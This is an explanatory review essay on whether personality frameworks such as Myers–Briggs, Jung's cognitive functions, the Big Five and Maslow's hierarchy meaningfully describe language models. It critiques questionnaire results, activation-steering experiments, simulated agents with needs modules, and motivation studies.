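| ChatGPT-3.5 | OEJTS | ENTJ | 7 of 15 runs | Heston and Gillette |
| Claude 3 Opus | OEJTS | INTJ | 15 of 15 runs | Heston and Gillette |
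| Gemini Advanced | OEJTS | INFJ | 9 of 15 runs, contradicted by the letter counts | Heston and Gillette |
| Grok (2024) | OEJTS | INFJ | 8 of 15 runs | Heston and Gillette |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 16Personalities items | ENFJ | Same in all four versions | Fu and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 16Personalities items | ENFJ | 3 of 4 versions; otherwise ENTJ | Fu and colleagues |
| Mistral Small 24B | 16Personalities items | ENTJ | 3 of 4 versions; otherwise ENFJ | Fu and colleagues |
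| Qwen2.5 14B | 16Personalities items | ENTJ | Full precision only; otherwise ENFJ | Fu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16Personalities items | ENFJ | Same in all four versions | Fu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OEJTS | INTJ | 99 of 100 runs | Zonted |
| GPT-5.5 | OEJTS | INTJ | 100 of 100 runs | Zonted |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OEJTS | INTJ | 100 of 100 runs | Zonted |

Claude models were INTJ in both listed studies that tested them, though both used the OEJTS. OpenAI's models varied more. Huang and colleagues found ChatGPT to be ENFJ, while Pan and Zeng got ENTJ, which was also Heston and Gillette's most frequent result. GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 were both INTJ, on different tests. Gemini went from a doubtful INFJ to INTJ, but the two models are about two years apart and may actually answer differently. Within the Mistral and Qwen families, the type depends on model size.

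### How one answer changes a letter

The OEJTS has 32 items, eight for each letter of the type. Each answer scores from 1 to 5, so the total on each scale runs from 8 to 40, with a midpoint of 24. On the first scale, a total above 24 gives E and a total below 24 gives I.

Suppose a model's eight scores are 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 2.875, so the model is classed as an introvert. If only one of the 2s changes to a 4, the average rises to 3.125 and the model is classed as an extravert.

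That change is the smallest possible in Heston and Gillette's version of the test. They removed the neutral option and scored the remaining four as 1, 2, 4 and 5, so moving from "slightly agree" to the neighbouring "slightly disagree" shifts the total by two points.

Some labels are less fragile. GPT-5.5's total on the same scale was 16, according to Zonted, so at least three answers would have to change for its label to become extravert. Its other totals were even further from the midpoint. Publishing the four totals along with the letters would let readers see how close each result is to the midpoint, but even a result far from it can depend on the choice of questionnaire.

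### Types as a summary of style

Researchers can use Myers–Briggs types to describe chatbots without believing that a chatbot has a Jungian psyche. Heston and Gillette use "personality" to mean consistent patterns of response, and they want clinics to know about these patterns before giving patients access to a chatbot, because tone affects trust. Fu and colleagues cite users' complaints that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, even though it did better on benchmarks. Benchmarks don't measure that kind of difference, and a four-letter type is a quick way to describe it. Cui and colleagues treat the types as design options, so a developer who wants a warmer or more methodical assistant can choose from sixteen ready-made descriptions.

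Pan and Zeng call the MBTI pseudoscience but defend it as a rough indicator of ability, arguing that thinking answers reflect reasoning and judging answers reflect planning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave 15 thinking answers, more than any of the other four models. But Bloom also reached 15 after brief training on school problems, which did not make it nearly as capable as GPT-4. OpenLlama, a small model, gave 14 judging answers, as many as GPT-4, though GPT-4 answered fewer questions on that scale. A reasoning test would measure reasoning more directly.

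The argument from style is better, but a type is a useful summary only if it separates models that differ, and nearly every run of six competing products came out as INTJ. Zonted's *ai enneagram different types* reports that Big Five scores set Grok apart from three other models. It also reports the same four models' results on a test for the Enneagram, a popular scheme of nine types. The post claims four different dominant types, but Claude and GPT-5.5 were both fives and differed only in their secondary type. Even so, both tests found differences that the Myers–Briggs types did not show.

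A personality summary should also support the same conclusion whichever reasonable test produced it. Heston and Gillette suggest that introverted profiles may suit empathic listening. A clinic that followed this suggestion would choose Claude 3 Opus based on its Myers–Briggs type but avoid it based on its Big Five score.

### What would count as evidence of cognitive functions

Most of these results are INTJ, ENTJ, INFJ or ENFJ, and all four types have introverted intuition (Ni) as their first or second function. Someone who takes Jung's functions seriously could argue that the tests may all be measuring the same Ni, even though they give different letters.

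But this pattern follows from the scoring, because Myers's rule puts Ni in one of the first two places for any type with both N and J. The models got an N for liking abstract ideas and a J for liking plans, and Ni was inferred from those two letters. James Reynierse found no empirical support for this inference in people, so researchers can't simply assume it holds for models.

Evidence of Ni would first have to distinguish it from extraverted intuition (Ne). A tester could give models ambiguous stories and see whether they settle on one underlying meaning or keep producing alternatives. The difference would have to persist across topics and when the prompt asks for a different length or format, since post-training may simply have rewarded tidy answers. It would also have to predict something that the Big Five traits don't. If types matter, models on either side of the J–P cut-off should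 differ sharply, because INTJ and INTP share none of their first four functions.

None of these type studies measured functions separately or set such tasks. Fu and colleagues examined the network's layers, but only to follow its choice among seven answer options. Cui and colleagues came closest to having suitable models, since they trained both an INTJ and an INTP. However, they used the same sets of replies for I, N and T in both models and changed only the set for J or P, so the design did not treat Ni and Ne as different abilities.

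Tshimula and colleagues describe an experiment that used free writing instead of a questionnaire. The researchers trained a classifier to assign types to text and applied it to a model's social media posts and to its replies to other people's posts. It classified the model as ENTJ in the posts and INTP in the replies, while people kept the same type in both. The classifier was probably responding to the difference between an announcement and a reply. A real change of type is much less likely, because ENTJ and INTP share none of their first four functions in Beebe's scheme, and the model would have had to exchange its whole conscious personality between posting and replying.

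## Jung's eight functions as directions inside a model

Zai and colleagues, who scored Jung's functions separately, looked inside three small models for a direction for each one. They found that pushing a model along a direction changed its score on that function. Whether this shows that extraverted intuition (Ne) and the other seven functions exist inside these models depends on where the directions came from and what the scores measure.

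### How activation steering works

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes the list to the next layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers.

Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes, without further training. Suppose a network had only two numbers per token. If they average (5, 2) in cheerful texts and (1, 2) in gloomy ones, subtracting the second pair from the first gives (4, 0). Adding a multiple of (4, 0) to the activations should make the model's writing more cheerful, and subtracting it should make it gloomier.

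The difference includes everything that separates the two groups of texts on average. If the cheerful texts were also shorter, the direction would probably shorten the model's replies as well. How accurately a label describes a direction therefore depends on the choice of texts.

### From fictional characters to directions

Zai and colleagues needed texts from speakers who were high or low on each function. They took more than 2,100 fictional characters from an online quiz whose users had rated each character on pairs of descriptive words. For each character, they kept ten words on which the raters clearly agreed, such as "adventurous" and "spontaneous" for Aladdin. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then wrote a short self-description in each character's voice.

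Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B each played every character, using the self-description as instructions, and filled in the Jungian questionnaire in that role. This gave each character eight scores, one per function. For each function, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters and had the model answer five open questions as each of them. One question was about how the character responds when someone brings them a personal problem.

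The researchers averaged the activations over the words of these answers and subtracted the low group's average from the high group's. If u is the resulting direction and A the model's activation at some point in a text, steering replaces A with

A + λ‖A‖u/‖u‖

where the double bars mean length and λ sets the strength. At λ = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation itself, and a negative λ pushes the model towards the low-scoring characters. With the vector in place and no role assigned, the model filled in the questionnaire again.

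One strength of this design is that the directions came from free writing, while the test asked for numbers, so the directions do not just capture a habit of writing "5". Something in the way high-scoring characters talk also affects how the model rates itself. But people contributed only the descriptive words at the start. Models wrote the self-descriptions, assigned the function scores and produced the answers that measured the effect.

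### How far the scores moved

The researchers tried many layers and steering strengths and reported the lowest and highest average score for each function. The table gives the unsteered score, with that range in brackets.

| Function | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fe | 81.6 (39.7–92.4) | 77.3 (60.6–80.6) | 71.6 (57.9–81.8) |
| Fi | 89.5 (69.1–91.2) | 73.2 (65.2–74.9) | 78.9 (52.2–80.0) |
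| Ne | 85.6 (47.7–95.9) | 69.6 (59.6–75.1) | 81.4 (36.0–86.0) |
| Ni | 88.7 (70.6–89.6) | 69.2 (62.8–75.3) | 64.1 (56.4–70.9) |
| Se | 80.5 (51.7–89.0) | 71.5 (66.9–80.9) | 72.5 (41.9–80.3) |
| Si | 74.7 (33.7–85.4) | 76.0 (68.2–84.3) | 76.0 (65.4–83.4) |
| Te | 78.2 (69.8–81.5) | 77.1 (62.0–87.1) | 71.6 (64.3–79.3) |
| Ti | 87.9 (73.2–91.8) | 81.7 (69.3–85.8) | 78.2 (71.1–82.0) |

Steering lowered scores much more than it raised them. In 21 of the 24 cases, the score fell further below the starting point than it rose above it, and no function rose by more than 10.8 points. Llama's highest Ni score was only 0.9 points above its unsteered score and came from pushing the model slightly away from the high-Ni characters, so the increase is more likely to be noise than an effect of steering.

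Zai and colleagues attribute the small rises to the high starting scores. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives the same explanation for openness, which it found close to its maximum before any steering. High starting scores must be part of the reason, since Llama's Fi score started at 89.5 and could rise by at most 10.5 points. But Qwen's Fi score could have risen by almost 27 points and rose by only 1.7.

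Steering may also do little to strengthen traits that the models' assistant character already shows. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered two models on 53 traits. In one of them, steering greatly increased exaggeration and rudeness but did not increase respectfulness or dependability, which the model already showed. If Jungian functions behave similarly, the small rises are better evidence about the effects of post-training than about Jung's theory.

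The large drops may instead have occurred because adding a strong vector can damage a model's ability to follow the task. A model that picks numbers at random would average 50 on every function, and one that answers 1 to everything would score 30. Every low score in the table is above 30, and 19 of the 24 are above 50, so some mixture of careless answers and blanket disagreement could have produced any of them. The researchers' check for readable answer sheets would not detect this.

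Two comparisons would help settle this. One is to steer with a random vector of the same length and see how far the scores fall. The other is to check the remaining seven functions, because a specific loss of Ne should leave a function like Te roughly unchanged. Zai and colleagues did not test random vectors on the questionnaire, and for the single-function directions they report only the score of the function they were steering.

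### What the questionnaire counts as a function

Even a specific change in the Fi score might not reflect a change in introverted feeling, because the published negative items for Fi describe losing touch with one's values, becoming "obsessed with organizing and controlling the external world" under stress, and judging harshly when overwhelmed.

According to type theory, however, people led by introverted feeling behave this way under severe stress. The Myers-Briggs Company's *Core Characters™ and severe stress* explains that prolonged stress makes a person switch to their inferior function, the opposite of their leading one. For an INFP, that is extraverted thinking, which a practitioner quoted in MBTIonline's *The “in the grip” phenomenon that happens when you’re under extreme stress* associates with organizing the world. A handout from NALP, an American association for legal careers, lists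 "judgmental" and "critical of others" as signs of this state. A self-aware INFP should therefore agree with at least two of the three items, which would lower their Fi score.

Respondents score higher on these items if they claim to cope well. If steering makes a model more likely to report bad days, its Fi score will fall even if its stated values stay the same. But the negative items can change a score by at most 30 points, and five of the drops in the table were larger, so in those cases the model must also have agreed less with the positive items.

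Another problem is that the same questionnaire was used to select the characters and to measure the effect. It is as if the flatmate agency picked its tidiest applicants by questionnaire, coached other applicants to talk like them, and then found that the coached group scored higher on the same questionnaire. The agency would have learned something about how people with high tidiness scores talk, but it wouldn't have checked whether anyone was tidy at home.

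Zai and colleagues had no human readers judge the steered model's ordinary writing, and they acknowledge that a higher score shows only that a model reports a function more strongly. Having another model judge the writing would be cheaper but would add its own bias. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which used a model as judge, warns that such judges may overrate caricatures because the trait is easier to spot in them.

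Zai and colleagues write that their results "should not be read as evidence for Jungian theory" and that they use the eight functions only as convenient labels for kinds of behaviour. They removed 12 items that leaned towards the MBTI, shuffled the rest and never told the models that the test was Jungian. These precautions make deliberate role-play of Jungian types less likely, but they don't change what the remaining items measure.

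### Combining two functions

People who use Jung's functions usually discuss them in combination. A brainstorming assistant, for example, might need Ne to produce ideas and Ti to check their logic. Zai and colleagues found a direction for such a pair by ranking the characters by the sum of the two scores and repeating the procedure. Ti + Ne was the only pair they tested with the questionnaire, and on Llama its direction moved both scores.

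For twelve pairs, they tested whether the joint direction could be built by combining the two single ones. With the joint direction scaled to length 1, the residual is the length of the part that no combination of the two can supply. A residual of 0 means that the two single directions can be combined to give the joint direction exactly, and 1 means that the joint direction is perpendicular to both.

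On Llama, the average residual was 0.38, so a direction of length 1 would have a projection about 0.92 long on the plane. When the researchers used two unrelated functions to define the plane, the residual was 0.77, and for random noise it was 1.00. Qwen gave almost the same figures (0.35, 0.77 and 1.00). On Gemma, the residual was 0.19, against 0.38 for unrelated functions, which suggests that all its directions are more alike than those in the other two models.

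The single directions therefore make up much of each joint direction, but the procedure makes this likely for any pair of scores, even love of dogs and love of sailing. Characters with the highest sum of Ti and Ne will often be among the highest on Ti or Ne separately, so the groups overlap and have similar averages.

The residual for unrelated functions is 0.77, well below 1.00, so even directions for different functions have something in common. This overlap probably comes partly from characters who rate themselves highly on nearly everything. Aladdin, for example, scored high on most functions. Ranking characters on each function relative to their own average would reduce the overlap and better test whether the functions are distinct.

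The results only weakly support a prediction that Jung's theory suggests, that joint directions for opposite functions might be the hardest to build from single ones. In Beebe's scheme, a type's first and fourth functions are opposites, such as Ti and Fe, and a person finds it hard to develop both. Four of the twelve pairs are opposites of this kind. One of them, Si + Ne, was the hardest to build on all three models, with residuals between 0.60 and 0.68. But the other three averaged 0.33 on Qwen, the same as the eight pairs that make up the first two functions of a type.

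### The map of the eight directions

Zai and colleagues also plotted the eight directions in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which a set of points differs most. On all three models, Te lay close to Ti and Fe lay close to Fi, and the thinking pair pointed away from the feeling pair. Among the perceiving functions, Ne lay opposite Ni and Se lay opposite Si. The researchers compare this with Jung's division between judging and perceiving functions.

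The pattern resembles Jung's division less closely than it seems to, because the division doesn't imply that extraversion and introversion should separate the perceiving functions but hardly affect the judging ones. In Beebe's model, reversing the attitude of any function moves it between the conscious half of the personality and the shadow, so Te and Ti should be as far apart as Ne and Ni. The researchers noticed the pattern after making the map, and a different arrangement could have matched some other part of the theory.

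The pattern appeared in three models, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one network. However, all three tests used the same self-descriptions and the same questionnaire, and either could have produced the pattern. For instance, if the items for Te and Ti both mention logic, they will tend to select similar characters. A second questionnaire with different wording would show whether the pattern depends on the items.

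### What a direction for Ne would show

The missing controls might show that the Ne direction affects only Ne and that human readers can recognize the change. This would show that the network's activations distinguish speakers who jump between possibilities from speakers who don't, and that the distinction affects what the network writes. Someone who wanted a more inventive assistant could then use the direction.

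Finding a direction for extraverted intuition would show that the model can represent a style of talking, but not that it has a mental function of that name. The same procedure would probably find a direction for talking like a Leo, since models are trained on plenty of astrology and could play Leos, fill in a star-sign questionnaire and produce activations for proud and modest characters. Steering along that direction might well make the answers prouder, but that would not support astrology, because a model can represent a style whatever the merits of the theory that named it.

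Finding eight working directions would not show that there are eight functions, because the number of directions depends on how many labels the tester starts with. A label's direction may also reflect a real difference between people that is not one of the main ones. *Personality Latents* (2026) derived numerical summaries of people from their own writing, and a simple classifier could recover all four MBTI letters from these summaries better than chance. Given one thinking type and one feeling type, it could tell which was which about 74 per cent of the time. Yet none of the ten largest differences between people in the summaries was significantly related to any MBTI letter.

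To support the function theory, researchers would need to find the eight functions without building them into the method. They could collect varied answers from a model, look for the main differences without using Jungian labels, and see whether something like Ne and Ni emerged. They would also need evidence that the model relies on the Ne direction when it solves problems as the assistant, not only when it plays Aladdin.

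### The same method with the Big Five

Big Five directions are a useful comparison because the Big Five is much better supported than Jung's functions. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters and answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. For each trait, they used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted the characters' scores. The directions were nearly at right angles to one another.

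They also checked the directions on material outside the questionnaire. Each direction cleanly separated adjectives for people high on the trait from adjectives for people low on it. This is still a test of vocabulary, but the Jungian study has no check of this kind.

Steering gave mixed results. When the model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones, steering along the extraversion direction could move its choices from one group to the other. When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering no longer had any visible effect. They saw very little change in open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, though they note that personality may be hard to see in such answers. Still, if steering can change a questionnaire score but has so little effect on ordinary writing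 in a 70-billion-parameter model, the Jungian scores alone are a poor guide to how the smaller models would write.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, measured how steering one personality trait changed the others. They interviewed two 8-billion-parameter models and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers on each trait from 1 to 5. On Llama, switching from negative to positive steering on openness raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. Steering extraversion also changed neuroticism slightly more than it changed extraversion.

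Overlap between the directions could explain this, so the researchers adjusted all five to be exactly at right angles. Steering openness then raised it by 2.9 points but still lowered neuroticism by 3.0, and the answers became less fluent. Right angles inside the network therefore don't guarantee separate effects on what it writes, which also limits what one can conclude from the geometry Frising and Balcells reported. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model moves along a broader social dimension, from anxious and withdrawn to open and pleasant, rather than along five separate traits.

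More encouragingly, steering with the "nervous" direction in *PERSONA* (2026) mainly increased nervousness, even though that direction overlapped considerably with the one for "careless" (0.60, where 1 means identical). Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that simply adding several trait vectors together failed because the vectors interfered with each other. They propose a way of adjusting the vectors to prevent this. The amount of interference seems to depend on the traits, the models and how researchers extract the directions.

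This makes the Jungian study's unreported scores important. If pushing Ne down also lowers Fe, Se and Si, the researchers may have found eight versions of one direction, running from a confident, capable speaker to a troubled one. Reporting all eight scores for every direction would be enough to check this, and the data should already exist because the questionnaire covers every function each time.

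### Reinterpreting the functions as ways of updating a world model

Some researchers design agents around Jung's functions instead of looking for the functions inside a network. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the functions as the theoretical basis for controlling an agent's behavior, and gives each personality a dominant and an auxiliary function. If such an agent then acts like an INTJ, that shows the design works, but it isn't evidence that the model had the functions before the designers added them.

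Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, proposes a more ambitious reinterpretation of Jung's functions, based on world models. A world model is an internal picture of how things are, which a person or an AI system uses to make predictions and corrects when those predictions fail. Takahashi starts from the idea that people can observe the same event and try to work out different things about it. When a workplace introduces a new rule, one employee might ask whether it is consistent with the other rules, while another might ask who will be hurt by it.

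Takahashi rebuilds the eight functions from four areas of attention and two directions of change. The areas are concrete experience (S), possibilities and ideas (N), structure (T), and relationships and personal meaning (F). In each area, a person can explore (the extraverted form) or stabilize (the introverted form). Ne opens up further possibilities, while Ni draws them together into one meaning. Te tests a structure against outside results, and Ti tightens its definitions. Takahashi treats the sixteen types as a rough map of continuous differences and says they are not the foundation of the theory.

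Unlike the traditional account, this one drops the fixed types and describes each function as something a system does with information, so one could in principle look for it in a machine. For example, one could measure whether a model's list of explanations for an event grows or shrinks as more evidence arrives.

So far, though, the proposal only redescribes Jung's functions, and no experiments have tested it. It is also unclear whether it fits the map drawn by Zai and colleagues. In the proposal, the two forms of a function share an area but change it in opposite directions. The shared area could explain why Te lies close to Ti, and the opposite directions could explain why Ne lies far from Ni. The proposal therefore can't predict whether two forms will be close or far apart unless it specifies in advance when the area should matter more than the direction.

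## Maslow's needs as read in people and as written into simulated agents

Researchers have mostly used Maslow's hierarchy with language models in two ways. Some test whether a model can tell what a person needs and what the person will do about it. Others build simulated people for social research and write needs into the program that runs them. A careless summary of either kind of study can sound like a discovery about the model itself, such as "GPT-4o scores 81 per cent on human-like motivation" or "the agents put food before friendship".

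### Guessing what a character wants

*MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 short scenarios, each about a character with a stated background, and three multiple-choice questions on each. One question gives the character's action and asks for the motive, another gives the motive and asks for the action, and the hardest gives only the character and the situation and asks for both. The scenarios cover Maslow's five levels, which are subdivided using the psychologist Steven Reiss's 16 narrower desires, such as curiosity, status and family. Many scenarios came from Amazon reviews and blog posts. For example, someone who buys a phone with a long battery life for travelling counts as having a safety need.

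Language models drafted the questions, and the researchers revised them by hand. Five people then answered each question. The researchers corrected the answer key where it conflicted with those answers, so the right answer is the one most people would choose.

GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 models, at 80.9 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing among the six options. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 57.2 per cent, and those with more than 34 billion averaged 71.3. All 29 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The scores also depend on the mix of questions, because the researchers used strong models to label each question easy, medium or hard and then balanced the three groups.

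Asking the models to reason step by step lowered most scores, including GPT-4o's, which fell to 76.3 per cent. Yong and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned towards the most logical answer, whereas people would choose the one that suited the situation. They also found that the models were too rational and idealistic about people and had the most difficulty with love and belonging.

A high score shows that a model can predict what a person in a described situation is likely to want. That is useful for a companion chatbot or a social simulation, but a model with no needs could score 100 per cent, so the score isn't evidence for or against the claim that models have needs. Yong and colleagues ask whether models can "truly understand and exhibit human-like motivations", but their questions test only understanding. The questions also don't test prepotency, because they don't follow a character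 whose lower needs are gradually met.

### Approving other people's needs

*PAPERSPLEASE* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) had each model play a border inspector in a fictional country, a setting borrowed from the video game *Papers, Please*, and decide on pleas from people whose documents were incomplete. The study used Clayton Alderfer's theory, which reduces Maslow's five levels to three: existence (survival and safety), relatedness (ties to other people) and growth. One applicant was fleeing a drought, another was looking for a lost mentor, and a third had an invitation to present software at a technology summit. The instructions warned of severe consequences for breaking the rules but let the inspector approve "a very limited number" of people on moral grounds.

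The table gives the number of approvals out of 100 pleas of each kind.

| Model | Existence | Relatedness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 47 | 74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89 | 53 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83 | 11 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model followed Alderfer's order of existence, relatedness and growth. Three put existence first but ranked growth above relatedness, possibly because applicants with growth needs often have something to offer the country that an inspector might care about, like the programmer with security software.

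Most of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent reversal of the order comes from refusals. It gave no decision on 13 of the existence pleas and on only three of the other 200. Among the pleas it decided, it approved 95 per cent of those for existence, 93 per cent for relatedness and 97 per cent for growth, which is hardly a preference.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet denied every applicant, so this test couldn't show how it ranked the needs. When Myung and colleagues required the models to approve exactly one of three applicants, Claude favoured existence needs, as did GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3. Whether a model appears responsive to need can therefore depend on what its role allows.

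The test is more useful for finding bias. When the researchers added a line giving the applicant's gender, race or religion, approvals changed even though the need was the same. Llama 4 Maverick approved fewer people from most groups, and its approvals fell most for Black, Asian and Hindu applicants.

Maslow and Alderfer describe what people pursue when they lack something themselves. The inspector lacks nothing and is judging whose claim is most urgent, so even a model that always put existence first would not be showing a need of its own. A well-fed human inspector could make the same choice. Myung and colleagues treat Alderfer's order as what humans would expect, but they did not test human inspectors, who might not follow the order either.

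### A need stored as a number

In a simulated town, a language model plays each resident, and the program repeatedly prompts it for what the resident does next. A needs module is the part of the program that tracks what the resident lacks and passes this to the model. The idea is common enough that *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes "Hierarchy of Needs" among its simulator's 50 ready-made scenarios.

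Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, describe such a module in detail. It stores hunger, tiredness and other needs as numbers from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). The language model estimates the starting levels from facts such as the resident's age and health and the time of day. For bodily needs, the program then applies a formula at each step:

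N(t) = min{N_max, N(t − 1) + Inc(t) − ΔN(t − 1)}

N is the level of the need, Inc is its natural increase and ΔN is the amount that the resident's last action satisfied. A meal lowers hunger once, and hunger then rises again. N_max is the maximum level.

Safety and social needs do not increase at a fixed rate. The language model compares recent events with the resident's memories and estimates how much each need should change. In one sample output, a rejection raises the resident's social need.

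Once a need is active, the model lists actions that might satisfy it and scores each from 0 to 1 on three criteria: how much the resident would like it, how other people would view it and how feasible it is. The program weights the criteria and chooses the action with the highest weighted total. For a hungry resident, the sample scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for cooking at home, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for ordering delivery. With equal weights, cooking averages 0.80 and delivery 0.67, so the resident cooks. With enough weight on feasibility, the resident would order delivery instead. The model then writes out the steps, from leaving the office and buying ingredients to eating dinner, and the meal lowers the stored hunger.

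This agent has something that functions as a need, in a thin sense, because going without food changes what it pursues and eating reverses the change. But the need belongs to the program that the designers built around the language model. If they replaced the model, the stored hunger would remain, and they could delete the hunger variable without changing the model.

*CitySim* (2025) uses Maslow's needs to set a resident's long-term goals. The program calculates what share of the day the resident's needs were above set thresholds, which count as satisfied. It also checks for financial stress (income below 90 per cent of expenses) and isolation (fewer than three different contacts in a week). Every month, or after an event such as a change of job, it passes this information to the language model, which writes new goals. The designers therefore choose which shortages are included in the information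 the model uses.

### Where the order comes from

Yan and colleagues give no formula for deciding which need becomes active when several are high. A small example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a resident has only two needs, food and company. Hunger starts at 0.6 and loneliness at 0.9, both rise by 0.1 at each step up to a maximum of 1, and eating or seeing friends lowers the matching need by 0.4. The designer could use any of these rules:

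- Food first: eat if hunger is at least 0.5, and otherwise see friends.
- Highest first: act on whichever need is higher.
- Company first: see friends if loneliness is at least 0.5, and otherwise eat.

The table shows what the resident does at each step, with hunger and loneliness in brackets.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food first | Eat (0.6, 0.9) | Friends (0.3, 1.0) | Friends (0.4, 0.7) | Eat (0.5, 0.4) |
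| Highest first | Friends (0.6, 0.9) | Eat (0.7, 0.6) | Friends (0.4, 0.7) | Eat (0.5, 0.4) |
| Company first | Friends (0.6, 0.9) | Friends (0.7, 0.6) | Eat (0.8, 0.3) | Eat (0.5, 0.4) |

Under the food-first rule, the resident ignores severe loneliness until it has eaten and then turns to its friends, much as Maslow would predict. The company-first rule reverses this order with the same needs, starting levels and rates. Neither result requires running a language model, and a paper reporting that the residents "put food before friendship" would be describing a rule the designer had coded.

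If hunger rose much faster than loneliness, a resident under the highest-first rule would spend most of its time eating, and an observer might mistake this for a hierarchy. A designer can also let the language model choose which need to act on. The order would then depend on the prompt and on what the model has learned about people, so it would be harder to inspect than a rule.

### What removing the needs module tests

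Yan and colleagues tested their module by simulating how people move around Beijing and comparing the results with the recorded movements of 159 people over seven days. The module reduced the error in how far people ranged from 0.371 to 0.023, and the error in how many places they visited each day from 0.433 to 0.038. The simulated residents' intentions over a day also matched the real pattern more closely.

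This is good evidence that the module makes the agents' movements more lifelike. It doesn't show that Maslow's hierarchy is responsible, because removing the module removes the stored levels, their changes over time and Maslow's categories together. The agents with needs also had regular daily peaks in needs such as hunger and tiredness, but two counters with no ranking could produce those peaks. Act2Loc, an older method for generating movement data, came almost as close on how far people ranged (0.024) and how many places they visited (0.042). The needs module's advantage was clearer on intentions.

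### Telling a hierarchy from a longer list of goals

If a designer instructs some agents to pursue all of Maslow's needs in order and others only to survive, any difference in their behavior may come from the additional goals rather than the ranking. An agent told to value friendship and achievement will probably spend time on both, whatever their order.

A fairer comparison would give agents the same needs in the same words and change only the ranking. One group would get Maslow's order, another a shuffled order, such as esteem before food, and a third no order at all. A fourth group, with equally long instructions about unrelated goals such as keeping a diary, would show how much of the difference comes from having more to do.

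The researchers would then have to take away what the agents need, such as food or friends, and later give it back. If the needs form a hierarchy, an agent that runs out of food should neglect its friends and projects until it has eaten, but an agent that loses its friends should keep securing food as before. If the needs are equally important goals, either loss should shift about the same amount of effort towards whatever is missing.

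If the agents with shuffled instructions follow the shuffled order, the ranking came from the instructions. If every group secures food first, the ranking must have another source, though not necessarily a hierarchy of needs in the model. The rules of the simulated world may make food a condition for everything else. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for survival behaviour that nobody had programmed, in a world where agents die when their energy reaches zero. The model has also learned from many texts in which hungry people look for food. Researchers could test the first explanation by removing the penalty for going hungry, and the second by replacing food and friendship with invented resources that have no such associations.

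Biro's bachelor's thesis, *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?* (2026), includes some profiles that would suit a related test. Biro gave two small Gemma models a person's needs, scored from 1 to 5 for each of Maslow's five levels, and had the models predict which of six actions the person would take in a dilemma. Some profiles had one dominant need. Two others combined a strong need for self-actualization with an equally strong physiological or safety need. Biro considers this combination implausible under Maslow's theory, although Maslow allowed for artists who create despite hunger.

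If a model applied the hierarchy, it should make much the same predictions for someone who is hungry and ambitious as for someone who is only hungry. If it treated the needs as an unranked list, its predictions should fall between those for the hungry person and the ambitious one. Biro's six actions can't directly show which of these a model does, because the actions differ in how well they fit a value built into the dilemma, and a change of action doesn't show which need the model prioritized. The profiles also had only modest effects overall. A better test would offer actions that each serve a single need, though it would still measure the model's predictions about people.

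## Tests of whether models have wants or needs of their own

The studies of Maslow's needs so far were about people's needs, or about needs that a designer had written into a program. A few experiments come closer to testing whether models have wants or needs of their own. Researchers have asked models how motivated they are, put them in a simulated world where they can starve, and charged them for the conversations they say they like.

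Li and colleagues asked models how confident they were, from 0 to 100, about handling six kinds of request. They did not use a motivation questionnaire made for people because, they argue, such questionnaires presume inherent needs, which a model may lack. For example, a model can give itself a high score on the Love of Money Scale, but the score means little if the model has nothing to spend money on. When the researchers changed "can" to "cannot" in their own statements, a consistent model's ratings should have reversed, but for several models, including ChatGPT and Mistral 7B, the ratings for the two versions showed almost no agreement.

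Questionnaires are a poor test of whether a model has needs, because a score on a scale of needs can't show that the respondent has any. This doesn't settle whether a model has needs. An experimenter could take something away from the model and record what it does, without assuming the answer in advance.

### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 1 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, such as explaining code, planning a holiday or counting to a billion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model rated every task twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. The category of the task accounted for 68 per cent of the variance in the ratings, with programming near the top and repetitive work near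 the bottom.

The ratings also matched the models' choices. In separate sessions, the models were told to choose one of two tasks and do it, but the software stopped them once they had chosen. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average, but when it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly. This is the study's best evidence, because a model could not repeat a rating it had given earlier in the conversation.

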